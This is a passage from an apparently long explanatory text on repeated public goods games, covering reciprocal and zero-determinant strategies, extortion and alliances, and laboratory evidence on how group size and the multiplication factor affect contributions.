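If Anna withholds once by mistake, she contributes alone in the next round and earns 0.5, while the others keep their endowments and earn 1.5. All four have now withheld once, so they all contribute again. Each has earned 3 over the two rounds.

The proof that this is an equilibrium is short. Together, the four players can earn at most 8 per round. A player who changes strategy cannot earn more than any of the other three, so she gets at most a quarter of that total, which is the 2 she was already earning. The argument holds for every r between 1 and N, so a low r does not require a longer punishment.

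The general guarantee assumes that players give future rounds full weight, without discounting. If the ending is uncertain, Anna gains 0.5 now by free riding once, but loses 1.5 in the next round when she repays. This is unprofitable if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for the grim trigger. The two thresholds also match for other values of r and N. One round of repayment is enough because Anna gives up her endowment and gets nothing from the others. However, this calculation covers only the most obvious way to cheat.

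The strategies compare as follows in the running example:

| Strategy | Loss to the group from one slip | Average payoff of someone who never contributes | Average payoff of each other player | What players must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1, then 4 in every later round | 1 | 1 | The total |
| Contribute if two others did | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | The total |
| All-or-none | 5 | 1.75 | 1.25 | The total |
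| Friendly rivalry | 4 | 1 | 1 | Each player's record |

The last column seriously limits the choice of strategy. The four students with envelopes learn only the total, so they would not know whom to punish or whether they had repaid their own debt.

The other drawback is how much players must remember. Murase and Baek had shown in earlier work that no friendly rival can work with a memory shorter than N rounds. Their own strategy needs 2N − 1 rounds so that it can correct any combination of N − 1 slips. In the worst case, someone slips again just as the group is about to recover. Each correction takes two rounds, and players must still remember the round when everyone last contributed. A full record contains 28 choices for four players, which allows about 268 million histories, and 3,160 choices for 40 players. In practice, a player mainly needs the last round and a count of how often each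 person has withheld a contribution.

This combination is rare among two-player strategies. Murase and Baek (2020) report in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* that only eight of the 65,536 strategies with a two-round memory have it. The five-rule strategy needs a three-round memory even with two players. If it remembered only two rounds, a partner could exploit it repeatedly by imitating someone who was repaying a debt.

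If enough slips push the group into universal free riding, it may stay there for a very long time, because the recovery rule works only if all players but one contribute by mistake in the same round. With four players who each slip 1% of the time, this happens about once in 250,000 rounds. Murase and Baek consider the dilemma solved because, as slips become rarer, collapse becomes rare even faster than recovery does. That is correct in the limit, but a group that collapses in a game of ordinary length may not recover before the game ends. In their simulations, with one slip in 10,000 decisions, pairs cooperated fully 99.9% of the time and groups of four 97.8%. They acknowledge that a fixed error rate may limit how large a group the strategy can support.

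In simulated populations the strategy did very well, especially in groups of three, where it displaced almost all the simple strategies that react only to the last round. For pairs, Murase and Baek proved that no newcomer has a better chance of taking over than one with no advantage. They have not proved this for larger groups, but in groups of three, none of the five million random newcomers they tried had a better chance than that.

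### When players see only the total

All-or-none players need to know only whether the total was full, zero or something in between, not who withheld. This works as long as missed contributions are rare, but in many real groups members are often unable to contribute, for example when a volunteer falls ill or a donor has a bad year.

*A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) models a group in which each member has a fixed probability of being able to contribute in each round, and only she knows whether she can. In the basic version, one contribution is enough to provide the good, as when one informed person shares a piece of news. Members see only whether the good was provided. If it was not, they stop contributing for a set number of rounds.

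A member who withholds in this version is caught only if nobody else was able to contribute. If each member is able half of the time, the chance of that is 50% in a pair, 12.5% in a group of four and 0.2% in a group of ten. But a larger group is more useful to a member who may be unable to contribute next time, so she has more to lose if cooperation stops. Wang and Zudenkova proved that when the cost of contributing is fairly high, adding members strengthens the incentive to contribute in small groups and weakens it in large ones. When the cost is low, adding members always weakens it.

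When players can make mistakes, punishment happens even if nobody cheats, so the best punishment is the shortest one that deters free riding. This often rules out the grim trigger.

Wang and Zudenkova also analysed a version closer to the public goods game, in which every contribution adds to the good and members see the total. Much as in a statistical test, members have to decide how low the total must be before they treat it as evidence that someone who could have contributed did not.

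Suppose each player in the running example is able to contribute 90% of the time and keeps her endowment otherwise. All four contribute in only 66% of rounds, even if everyone is honest. All-or-none then fails at every δ: a one-round punishment is too mild when it so often happens anyway. Longer punishments can work, and at δ = 0.9 the choice of trigger makes a considerable difference:

| The group stops contributing if | How often this happens when everyone is honest | Rounds of punishment needed | Average payoff per round |
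|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone's contribution is missing | 34% of rounds | 2 | 1.57 |
| At least two are missing | 5% of rounds | 4 | 1.77 |
| At least three are missing | 0.4% of rounds | No length is enough | – |

Honest players could earn at most 1.9, if they never had to punish anyone. Overlooking one missing contribution but punishing for longer when two are missing brings them closer to that maximum than reacting to every missing contribution. If they overlook two, a free rider triggers punishment so rarely that she can ignore it. Strict rules become impractical in larger groups because, with ten members, someone is unable to contribute in 65% of rounds.

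### Recent results for pairs

Much of the newest work on these strategies concerns two players. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations that play repeated games in pairs. Populations of 100 players with rare mutation stayed at low payoffs in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and a new random strategy in one of every hundred updates, the population reached the maximum payoff in all of them. In a simplified prisoner's dilemma, cooperation lasted even when the helper gave up as much as 99.7% of what the partner gained.

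Nowak argues that cooperation usually ends because reciprocators gradually become too lenient. In a large population, frequent mutation maintains a mix of strategies, which slows this drift. It also produces the reciprocators who can break up a population of free riders.

Researchers have not shown that this carries over to groups. The group results above come from small populations or assume that mutation is rare, so they may be too pessimistic. But cooperation could still be much harder to start in groups than in pairs, for the reason Boyd and Richerson gave.

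Two other recent advances have the same limitation. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked out which strategies can sustain full cooperation when a player reacts to her partner's last several moves. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, replaced the record of past moves with a running score. The score rises when both players do the same thing and falls when they don't, and a player cooperates only when it reaches her threshold. Players with different thresholds still cooperate well, whereas all-or-none players with different punishment lengths hardly cooperate. Using the score in a group would first require deciding how to count a round in which three of four players did the same thing.

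### Thresholds from games on a lattice

The often-quoted claim that cooperation survives only if r is above some value, such as 3.74, comes from a different kind of model. In that model, players sit on a square lattice, and each plays in five overlapping groups of five neighbours. A player either always contributes or never does. From time to time she compares her earnings with a neighbour's and may copy the neighbour's strategy.

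These players remember nothing and do not respond to what others did to them. Contributors survive because they form clusters in which they mostly benefit one another. In random groups of five, contributors would die out unless r was above 5, so clustering lowers the threshold from 5 to 3.74. The exact threshold also depends on the shape of the network and on how often players copy a neighbour who earns less.

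The figure is therefore not a minimum for an iterated game. Five players who remember one another can sustain full contribution with the grim trigger at r = 2 if δ is at least 0.375, and even at r = 1.2 if δ is at least 0.79. The word "round" can also cause confusion, because in a lattice model it usually means an opportunity to copy a neighbour. In simulations such as Pinheiro and colleagues', players both react to one another within a game and copy successful strategies between games. A paper's threshold applies to reciprocity only if a player's choice in the model depends on what her group did before.

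## How much one player can control the payoffs of the others

A player can choose her responses so as to control what the others earn. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how to do this in a long prisoner's dilemma. One player can force the two average payoffs into a fixed linear relation whatever strategy her partner uses. For example, she can make her gain from cooperation twice her partner's. Press and Dyson called strategies that enforce such a relation zero-determinant strategies.

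With four players, a rule of this kind consists of eight probabilities of contributing, one for each combination of the player's own choice in the last round and the number of the other three who contributed.

### How a rule can tie payoffs together

The simplest example is proportional tit for tat, in which a player contributes with a probability equal to the share of the other players who contributed in the last round. Suppose Anna uses it in the running example. Her lead in the table is her payoff in a round minus the average payoff of Ben, Clara and Dan.

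| Others who contributed | Anna's lead if she contributed | Anna's lead if she withheld | Her chance of contributing next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Anna contributed in the last round, she contributes again with probability 1 minus the amount by which her payoff fell short of the others' average; if she withheld, she contributes with probability equal to the amount by which her payoff exceeded that average. Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, its changes over a whole game add up to at most 1 in either direction, and so do her expected leads over the others. After 100 rounds, her expected average payoff is therefore within 0.01 of the others' average, whatever they did.

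The same method works for other relations. Anna picks a combination of payoffs that she wants to average zero and, after every outcome, changes her chance of contributing in proportion to its value. But her chance cannot rise after she contributes or fall after she withholds, so the combination must be zero or negative in one case and zero or positive in the other. This limits the relations she can enforce.

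Press and Dyson used matrix algebra instead. If every player looks back only one round, a square table can list the chance of moving from each outcome to each other one. The table has four rows for two players and 16 for four. The long-run average of any combination of payoffs is proportional to a determinant, a number calculated from a second table of the same size. One column of this second table contains the combination, and another depends only on Anna's rule. A determinant is zero when two columns are proportional, so Anna can make the average zero by choosing a rule that makes her column proportional to the one containing the combination. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) extended this argument to N players in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*.

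Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, used the argument about changing probabilities, which also covers opponents with longer memories, to show that the error in the average shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proved more generally that the summed expected error stays below a constant in any repeated game with a finite set of actions. This holds even if the opponents' behaviour never settles into a stable average, as when a player free rides in rounds 4 to 9, contributes in rounds 10 to 27, free rides in rounds 28 to 81, and so on.

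### Fixing what the others earn

Suppose Anna wants Ben, Clara and Dan to earn the same total in the long run, whatever they do. Their total in a single round is:

| Others who contribute | Their total if Anna contributes | Their total if Anna withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

After contributing, Anna can only become less likely to contribute, which corrects the total only if it was at or above her target. After withholding, she can only become more likely to contribute, so the total must have been at or below the target. The only target that meets both conditions is 4.5, or 1.5 each.

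One player can hold the average payoff of the other three at 1.5 by contributing with a probability equal to the share of them who did not contribute in the previous round. This is the reverse of proportional tit for tat. If the others never contribute, she always does and earns 0.5. If they always contribute, she never does and earns 2.5.

Pan and colleagues proved that a player can fix the others' total payoff only if r is at most N/(N − 2), because above that value the others can change their total by more than the player can offset. In the running example, Anna raises the others' total by (N − 1) × r/N, or 1.5, when she contributes. If the others all contribute instead of none, they raise it by (N − 1) × ((N − 1) × r/N − 1), which is also 1.5. Anna can only just offset what they do, so the example is exactly at the limit.

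With a factor r of 1.6, she could set the others' average anywhere from 1.2 to 1.4. In a group of three, a player can fix the others' average in every dilemma, but in a group of ten she can do so only if r is at most 1.25, and in a group of 40 only if it is at most about 1.05. According to *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (2025), the conditions are the same when players can choose any point between contributing and withholding. Pan and colleagues also showed that a player can never fix her own payoff. In the running example, Anna's choice changes her payoff by only 0.5, while the others can change it by 1.5.

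Fixing the others' total payoff does not encourage them to contribute. If Ben stops contributing while Clara and Dan continue, Anna replaces a third of what he withholds. He therefore gains 0.67 per round instead of the usual 0.5, and Clara and Dan lose 0.67 between them.

### Demanding a larger share

A player can also demand a fixed multiple of the others' surplus, meaning what they earn above the 1 unit each would get if nobody contributed. Press and Dyson called this extortion.

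In the running example, Anna can get twice the others' average surplus by contributing with probability k/9, where k is the number of other players who contributed in the last round. If all three always contribute, she contributes in a third of rounds. She then earns 2.33 and they earn 1.67 each, so her surplus is 1.33 and theirs is 0.67.

Pan and colleagues found that this multiple has a ceiling once r exceeds N/(N − 1). Relative to the others' average surplus, the ceiling is

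r(N − 1) / (r(N − 1) − N)

which is 3 in the running example. (They state it relative to the others' total surplus, which makes it 1.)

The others, taken as a subgroup, gain when one of them contributes if r is greater than N/(N − 1), because together they receive (N − 1) × r/N for each unit that member gives up. In the running example, r is above this threshold of 1.33. When Ben contributes one unit, he, Clara and Dan receive 1.5 between them, a net gain of 0.5, or 0.17 each on average. Anna receives 0.5, three times their average gain, and she cannot reduce their gain any further because she is already contributing nothing.

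If r is below N/(N − 1), the other players together lose by contributing unless Anna contributes too. She can contribute just enough to leave them as small a surplus as she likes. But with four players and r below 1.33, each player's surplus would be less than 0.33 even if everyone contributed fully.

The ceiling is therefore no more than an ordinary free rider gets. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, list always free riding as a zero-determinant strategy with exactly this ratio. Larger groups leave less room for extortion:

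| Players | Largest r at which one player can fix the others' total | Ceiling on extortion if r = 2 | Ceiling on extortion if r/N = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.29 |
| 40 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 1.05 |

### Fair and generous players

Hilbe and colleagues call a strategy fair if it keeps a player's average payoff equal to the others' average. Proportional tit for tat does this in the public goods game for every group size and every r. The threshold versions of tit for tat from the previous section do not enforce any linear relation between payoffs. A fair player only makes her own payoff equal to the others' average, so if Ben always free rides and Clara always contributes, Ben still earns more than Clara.

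A generous player accepts more than her share of any shortfall from the full-cooperation payoff, which is 2 each in the running example. She might keep the others' average shortfall at 80% of her own, so that if she earns 1, they earn 1.2 on average. She always contributes after a round in which everyone contributed, and after other outcomes she is usually somewhat more likely to contribute than a player using proportional tit for tat.

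Limited generosity can sustain full contribution. Suppose Ben, Clara and Dan all use the 80% rule and Anna always free rides. She averages 1.69 and they average 1.23, but she would have earned 2 by contributing. If each of them had instead kept the other players' average shortfall at 60% of their own, she would average 2.13 and free riding would pay. Hilbe and colleagues proved that the percentage must be at least (N − 2)/(N − 1) to deter free riding. This is 67% with four players and 89% with ten, so a generous strategy has to be almost fair in large groups.

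These rules are easier to apply than the friendly-rivalry strategy, which requires a record of each player's choices. Under these rules, a player needs to know only how many others contributed in the last round, and in the all-or-nothing game she can work that out from the total.

### Alliances

Hilbe and colleagues showed that an alliance of players who agree to use the same zero-determinant strategy can enforce more extreme relations between payoffs than one player can. If the alliance includes at least (r − 1)/r of the group, its strategy can be arbitrarily extortionate, and it can hold the outsiders' average surplus at zero.

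In the running example, this takes two of the four players. If neither ally ever contributes, the two outsiders can at best break even, because contributing is profitable only when more than N/r players contribute, and N/r is 2. In a group of 40, an alliance needs 20 members if r is still 2, and 38 if r is 20, because three outsiders could then profit by contributing on their own.

A larger alliance has to contribute a little to keep outsiders from earning less than they would if nobody contributed. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each contribute with a probability of one fifth times the number of other players who contributed in the last round. If Dan always contributes, each ally contributes a third of the time. Dan then earns 1, and the allies earn 1.67 each. However, Dan would also earn 1 by never contributing, and the allies would then earn only 1 each. Since he gains nothing by contributing,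 the alliance may gain nothing from him, even with unlimited power to extort.

Alliances can also fix the outsiders' average payoff in games where no single player can. With 40 players and r = 2, 14 allies are enough to hold it at some level, and 20 can hold it at any level between 1 and 2.

In simulated groups of seven with r = 3, Hilbe and colleagues matched alliances with outsiders who followed randomly chosen rules. Extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over outsiders, but generous alliances earned more in absolute terms if they were large enough. Generous allies avoided long rounds of retaliation, which in fair and extortionate alliances also hurt fellow members. The outsiders could not change their rules, so the results do not show how an alliance would fare against people who adapt to it.

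Pan and colleagues at first concluded that players generally could not control the others' payoffs by colluding. In their published version, they accepted that these alliances can do so and proposed another kind, in which the colluders together enforce a relation among the payoffs even though none of them individually uses a zero-determinant strategy.

### How much future is needed

The results so far are for a very long game in which every round counts equally. In *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, Govaert and Cao (2019) calculated what a player can enforce when another round follows with probability δ.

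When the ending is uncertain, the first round always affects the average. Suppose Anna uses proportional tit for tat, starts by contributing, and finds that nobody else ever contributes. She falls 1 unit behind in the first round and never makes it up. At δ = 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average, so the gap is equivalent to 0.1 per round. Govaert and Cao proved that no player can guarantee exact equality at any δ below 1. This matters little in long games, because the gap per round under proportional tit for tat is at most 1 − δ.

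Other relations are possible if δ is high enough. An extortioner has to start by free riding, since otherwise the others could take advantage of her first contribution, while a generous player has to start by contributing. Let s be the others' average surplus as a fraction of the extortioner's, or their average shortfall as a fraction of the generous player's. In both cases the required δ is

[1 − (1 − s)(r − r/N)] / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − r/N)]

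For the running example this gives:

| s | Extortioner's surplus relative to the others' average | Required δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 times | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 0.33 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 times | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 times | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 times | 0.89 |
| 1 | equal | not possible |

A player can enforce the harshest extortion even in a one-round game, because it consists of never contributing. Relations closer to equal payoffs require longer games. Generous players can sustain full contribution only if s is at least 0.67, which requires a δ of at least 0.6. The minimum δ is lower for the grim trigger (0.33) and all-or-none (0.5).

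### How the others respond

If several players try to extort, they reduce what there is to share. The next table shows what happens in the running example when some players demand twice the others' average surplus and the rest always contribute:

| Extortioners | Payoff of each extortioner | Payoff of each contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | – |

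With three extortioners, the last contributor would be better off free riding, and then everyone would earn 1. Four extortioners who each demand more than 1.5 times the others' surplus are in equilibrium, but none of them gets any surplus. If their demands are milder, one of them can gain by switching to unconditional contribution, because the other three will contribute enough in response. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) describes the same problem in two-player games, where extortioners cancel out each other's advantage unless they become generous.

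A single extortioner may fail to get the others to contribute. Her rule ties her surplus to theirs, so they do best as a group by contributing fully, but each of them decides alone. If Anna uses proportional tit for tat, and Clara and Dan do not respond to Ben's contributions, each token Ben contributes leads Anna to contribute another third of a token. This raises his return per token from 0.5 to 0.67, so he still loses by contributing. If Anna demands twice the others' surplus, his return rises only to 0.56.

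More generally, if k players use proportional tit for tat and the others' choices are fixed, a contributor's return per token is r/(N − k), as if those k players had left the group. In a pair, one such player raises the return to r, so the other player always gains by contributing. In the running example, Ben breaks even if two of the others use the rule and gains if all three do. With 40 players and r = 2, he gains only if all 39 others use it. The control that Press and Dyson found is therefore much better at inducing cooperation in pairs than in groups.

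Li and Hao proved that one player can have a strategy that makes full contribution the best possible outcome for each of the others only if r is above N/2. In the running example r is exactly N/2, so Anna has no such strategy. If Ben free rides while Clara and Dan always contribute, he earns at least 2, the same as from full contribution, even if Anna never contributes again. When r is above N/2, Anna's grim trigger alone makes any free rider worse off than under full contribution.

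But the others still have to discover this. Li and Hao simulated three-player games with r = 2, in which players without a fixed strategy used a learning algorithm. One learner facing two players with fixed strategies of this kind soon learned to contribute. With one fixed player and two independent learners, cooperation collapsed, because each learner kept changing the conditions the other was adapting to. Cooperation recovered when the fixed player announced her strategy and the two learners acted as an alliance.

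Hilbe and colleagues ran similar simulations with r = 2, in which one player kept the same zero-determinant strategy while the others could switch among five. In small groups, the others tended to become cooperative if the fixed player was fair, generous or extortionate, and she earned most by being fair. In groups of eight, her strategy hardly affected theirs, except that they started free riding if she always contributed.

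When everyone in a population of 100 could switch strategies, extortioners helped cooperation to start in groups of four. An extortioner among free riders earns the same as they do, so extortion can spread by chance, and generous players can then replace the extortioners. In groups of eight, free riders and extortioners prevailed, partly because the generous strategy in these simulations used the 80% rule, which cannot deter free riders in groups of more than six. But average payoffs also fell with group size when Hilbe and colleagues allowed every strategy that depends on the last round.

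The evidence on how people respond comes from two-player games, and it is mixed. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated twice as often with generous strategies as with extortionate ones, although full cooperation would have earned them the most against either. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computers, and the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long and people knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may be more willing to give in to a program that cannot change its strategy than to a person who might.

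## Setting the multiplication factor and group size: evidence from experiments

In a single round or a game with a known last round, a self-interested player contributes nothing when r is between 1 and N. In experiments, people's contributions vary with both r and N, and the effect of each depends on the other.

### Groups of 4 to 100

Isaac and Walker's *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988) compared groups of four and ten at returns per token of 0.3 and 0.75. Multiplying each return by the number of players gives an r of 1.2 or 3 in the groups of four and 3 or 7.5 in the groups of ten.

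Larger groups gave more, less or about the same as smaller ones, depending on which conditions are compared. At a return of 0.3, groups of ten gave 29% of their endowments and groups of four gave 13%. At a return of 0.75, groups of ten gave 46% and groups of four gave 50%. In the two conditions where r was 3, the larger groups gave less, since ten players with a return of 0.3 gave 29% and four players with a return of 0.75 gave 50%.

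Isaac and Walker concluded that larger groups do worse when adding players lowers the return per token, but that the number of players has no effect of its own. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton reanalysed the data in *Cooperation in Small Groups* (2013), the source of the percentages above, and found the difference at a return of 0.3 statistically significant. The number of players may therefore matter when the return is low.

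Isaac and colleagues extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. Paying groups of this size in cash was too expensive, so most students earned up to three points towards a course grade out of 100. They logged in from campus computers, and each round lasted several days. Average contributions over the ten rounds, again as Nosenzo and colleagues calculated them, were as follows:

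| Players | r at a return of 0.3 | Contributions | r at a return of 0.75 | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 18% | 3 | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 26% | 7.5 | 44% |
| 40 | 12 | 44% | 30 | 39% |
| 100 | 30 | 40% | 75 | 38% |

The factors in this table are easy to get wrong because Isaac and colleagues list their conditions by return. With 40 players, a return of 0.3 means that r is 0.3 × 40 = 12. Their figures for the gains from cooperation confirm this. Each player had 50 cents' worth of tokens per round and would have gained $5.50 from full cooperation, ending up with $6, or 12 times 50 cents. Misreading the return of 0.3 as a 30% surplus would give a factor of 1.3, which in a group of 40 is a return of only about 0.03.

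Isaac and colleagues tested a return of 0.03 separately, in seven groups of 40. Contributions started lower than at 0.3 and fell much faster. So people in these large groups responded to the return, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.75 made no clear difference. A return of 0.3 is low for four people, who can gain only 20% by cooperating, but very high for 40, who can multiply their income by 12.

In the course-credit experiments, the computer recorded a contribution of zero when a student failed to log in. In the later rounds this happened in 35–45% of cases in the groups of 100, and in up to 60% of cases in the groups of four with a return of 0.3. Some of the apparent free riding in small groups may therefore have reflected a lack of interest in a game with little to win. However, the small groups behaved much like Isaac and Walker's groups, which had played for cash in a single session. Three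 groups of 40 that played for cash at a return of 0.3 gave more than the students who played for credit.

### When larger groups do worse

Nosenzo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 364 students at the University of Nottingham, adding groups of two and three. Each student had 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and saw what every group member gave.

| Players | Return | r | First round | All rounds | Last round |
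|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 52% | 23% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 77% | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 71% | 55% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 74% | 65% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 6 | 77% | 49% | 19% |

At the low return, groups of eight gave about twice as much as groups of four. The groups of eight started higher, and contributions fell at a similar rate in both. At the high return, groups of every size started at about the same level, but contributions fell faster in larger groups.

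Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that group size has two opposite effects on contributions. A contributed token benefits more people in a larger group, which encourages anyone who cares about them. But a larger group is more likely to include a free rider, who discourages the others. At a return of 0.75, the second effect dominates because first-round contributions are already too high for the extra benefit to raise them much.

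The evidence that larger groups do worse at a high return is not strong. Much of it comes from the results for pairs. Groups of three gave less than groups of four, and the drop in contributions from 65% in groups of four to 49% in groups of eight was significant only at the 10% level. In an earlier experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter, which Nosenzo and colleagues list, larger groups gave more at the same return of 0.75, with contributions of 50% in groups of five and 70% in groups of ten. Carpenter's players changed partners every round, so they had no lasting group in which cooperation could break down.

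In 2003, Jennifer Zelmer combined 27 public goods experiments in a statistical analysis and found a small positive effect of group size, significant at the 10% level. Some authors cite this as a positive effect and others as no effect, depending on whether they accept that level. An average over all experiments is of limited use because the effect appears to be positive at some returns and negative at others.

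### Olson's claim about large groups

A return of 0.3 is too high to test Olson's claim that large groups fail because each member gets back so little. Weimann and colleagues linked laboratories in four German cities over the internet, which let them test returns as low as 0.02. More than 5,000 people took part in groups of 8 to 100, and each person had €1.20 to allocate per round for ten rounds. Each condition had eight groups.

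A group of 100 with a return of 0.04 gave 23% on average, which was not significantly different from the 27% in groups of eight with a return of 0.25. Even with a return of 0.02, groups of 100 gave 13% on average. Weimann and colleagues therefore rejected Olson's claim.

But the comparison between 23% and 27% is not a fair test of it. The groups of eight had a factor of 2 and the groups of 100 had a factor of 4, so each token produced twice as much in the larger groups. Olson's argument applies when r stays fixed, and several of Weimann and colleagues' conditions allow that comparison:

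| r | Players | Return | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 0.06 | 25% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 30 | 0.04 | 26% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 60 | 0.02 | 26% | 11% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 42% | 27% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 32% | 13% |
| 2.4 | 40 | 0.06 | 36% | 19% |
| 2.4 | 60 | 0.04 | 36% | 20% |
| 3.6 | 30 | 0.12 | 37% | 26% |
| 3.6 | 60 | 0.06 | 40% | 26% |

At r = 2, groups of 100 gave half as much as groups of eight, a significant difference in the direction Olson predicted. But between 20 and 60 players, group size made almost no difference at a given r, even though the return fell by up to two thirds. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi held r fixed in groups of 2 to 501 and also found that cooperation fell with group size mainly among groups of fewer than ten.

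Olson was therefore right that a group tends to contribute less when more people share the same benefit, but most of the decline seems to occur as groups grow from a handful of people to a few dozen. His stronger claim, that large groups will not act at all without coercion or separate rewards, does not fit the first-round contributions, though it fits the end of the game better. By the tenth round, groups of 60 and 100 with a return of 0.02 gave only 3–4%. Even groups of 100 are far smaller than the trade unions and industries Olson wrote about, and participants knew from the instructions exactly how much everyone would gain by contributing.

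Weimann and colleagues looked for a single measure that combined both parameters to predict contributions. In their data, group size alone accounts for about 1% of the variation in average contributions between groups, the return per token for 29% and r for 50%. The best measure was the difference between the actual return and 1/N, the lowest return that creates a dilemma. It accounts for 63% when its effect is allowed to weaken as the difference grows. In the running example, the difference is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. It was 0.01 both for groups of 100 players with a return of 0.02 and for groups of 20 with a return of 0.06, and these groups contributed similar shares, 13% and 12%.

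They interpret the difference as a measure of how obvious the benefits of cooperation are. When it is small, a player may doubt that the others have noticed these benefits. That is plausible, but the difference also equals (r − 1)/N, each member's average net gain from a contributed token. People may give more because the group gains more, regardless of what they think the others have noticed.

In an earlier report on largely the same sessions, *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2014) applied this measure to other researchers' results. The measure helps explain why increasing the return matters most near the lower limit. In an experiment by Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe with groups of four, contributions rose a lot when the return increased from 0.3 to 0.5, but only a little more when it increased to 0.75.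 These returns correspond to multiplication factors of 1.2, 2 (as in the running example) and 3.

### Does r matter when people decide only once?

In a ten-round game, a player may contribute early in the hope that others will follow. A higher r makes this more attractive, because the others need to give less for her to recover what she gave. To test whether r matters for any other reason, researchers need players who will not meet again.

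van den Berg and colleagues recruited 648 people through Amazon's online labour market and gave them new partners in every round, always in groups of three. Each participant played with one of 12 multiplication factors. In the first round, contributions were 38% at the lowest factor, 1.1, and 68% at the highest, 2.5. By their estimate, 80% of the response occurred below a return of 0.57, which for three players means a factor of about 1.7. But these participants knew they had ten rounds to play and had already completed two practice rounds, so the first round was not quite a single decision.

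Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023), in *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, had each participant make only one decision. Their 716 main participants were in groups of four with a return of 0.4 or 0.8, so r was 1.6 or 3.2. Some were students in a laboratory, some were students at home, and others came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. In all three samples, doubling the return had no significant effect on contributions or on what participants expected others to give.

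A higher return also raises the amount people can earn, so Struwe and colleagues added a version that combined the higher return with half the endowment. Contributions were then 5 percentage points higher than at the low return, but the difference was again not significant. In another 236 people who contributed before stating their expectations, the same comparison was significant until the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

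*Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size* (Gächter and Marino Fages, 2023) did find an effect of the return among Prolific participants. They first stated how many of ten tokens they would give for every possible average contribution by the other group members. They then made one ordinary decision and guessed what the others would give. The first study, with 936 people, used groups of 3 or 9 and a return of 0.4 or 0.8. The second, with 1,200 people, used groups of 3 or 30 and set r at 1.2 or 2.4, so the return in the larger groups was only 0.04 or 0.08.

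| Experiment | Players | Lower and higher r | Contributions at lower r | Contributions at higher r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van den Berg and colleagues, first round | 3 | 1.1, 2.5 | 38% | 68% |
| Gächter and Marino Fages, first study | 3 | 1.2, 2.4 | 40% | 50% |
| Gächter and Marino Fages, first study | 9 | 3.6, 7.2 | 43% | 49% |
| Gächter and Marino Fages, second study | 3 | 1.2, 2.4 | 38% | 47% |
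| Gächter and Marino Fages, second study | 30 | 1.2, 2.4 | 36% | 41% |
| Struwe and colleagues | 4 | 1.6, 3.2 | 42% | 42% |
| Struwe and colleagues, half endowment at higher r | 4 | 1.6, 3.2 | 42% | 47% |

Each participant in Gächter and Marino Fages' experiment saw only one return and one group size. Struwe and colleagues are therefore incorrect to suggest that participants responded to the return because they had first considered several returns. But filling in the table of responses did make participants think about how others might act, which could have made them more sensitive to the incentives.

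Another possibility is that Struwe and colleagues started at too high a factor. If most of the response occurs below a factor of about 1.7, as in van den Berg and colleagues' groups of three, an increase from 1.6 to 3.2 would miss most of it. Struwe and colleagues' pooled sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, so it could have missed a small effect. A high starting factor can't fully explain the results, though, because it doesn't fit well with the weak response in groups of 30, where r started at 1.2.

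The multiplication factor r probably affects people who decide only once, but much less than it affects groups that play together repeatedly. In Nosenzo and colleagues' groups of four, which expected to stay together for ten rounds, raising r from 1.2 to 3 increased first-round contributions by 34 percentage points.

### Why people respond to r

A higher r lowers the cost of giving and raises the benefit to others. If r rises from 2 to 3 in the running example, the cost of giving one unit falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the total benefit to the other three players rises from 1.5 to 2.25. A player who cares somewhat about other people's earnings therefore has two reasons to give more.

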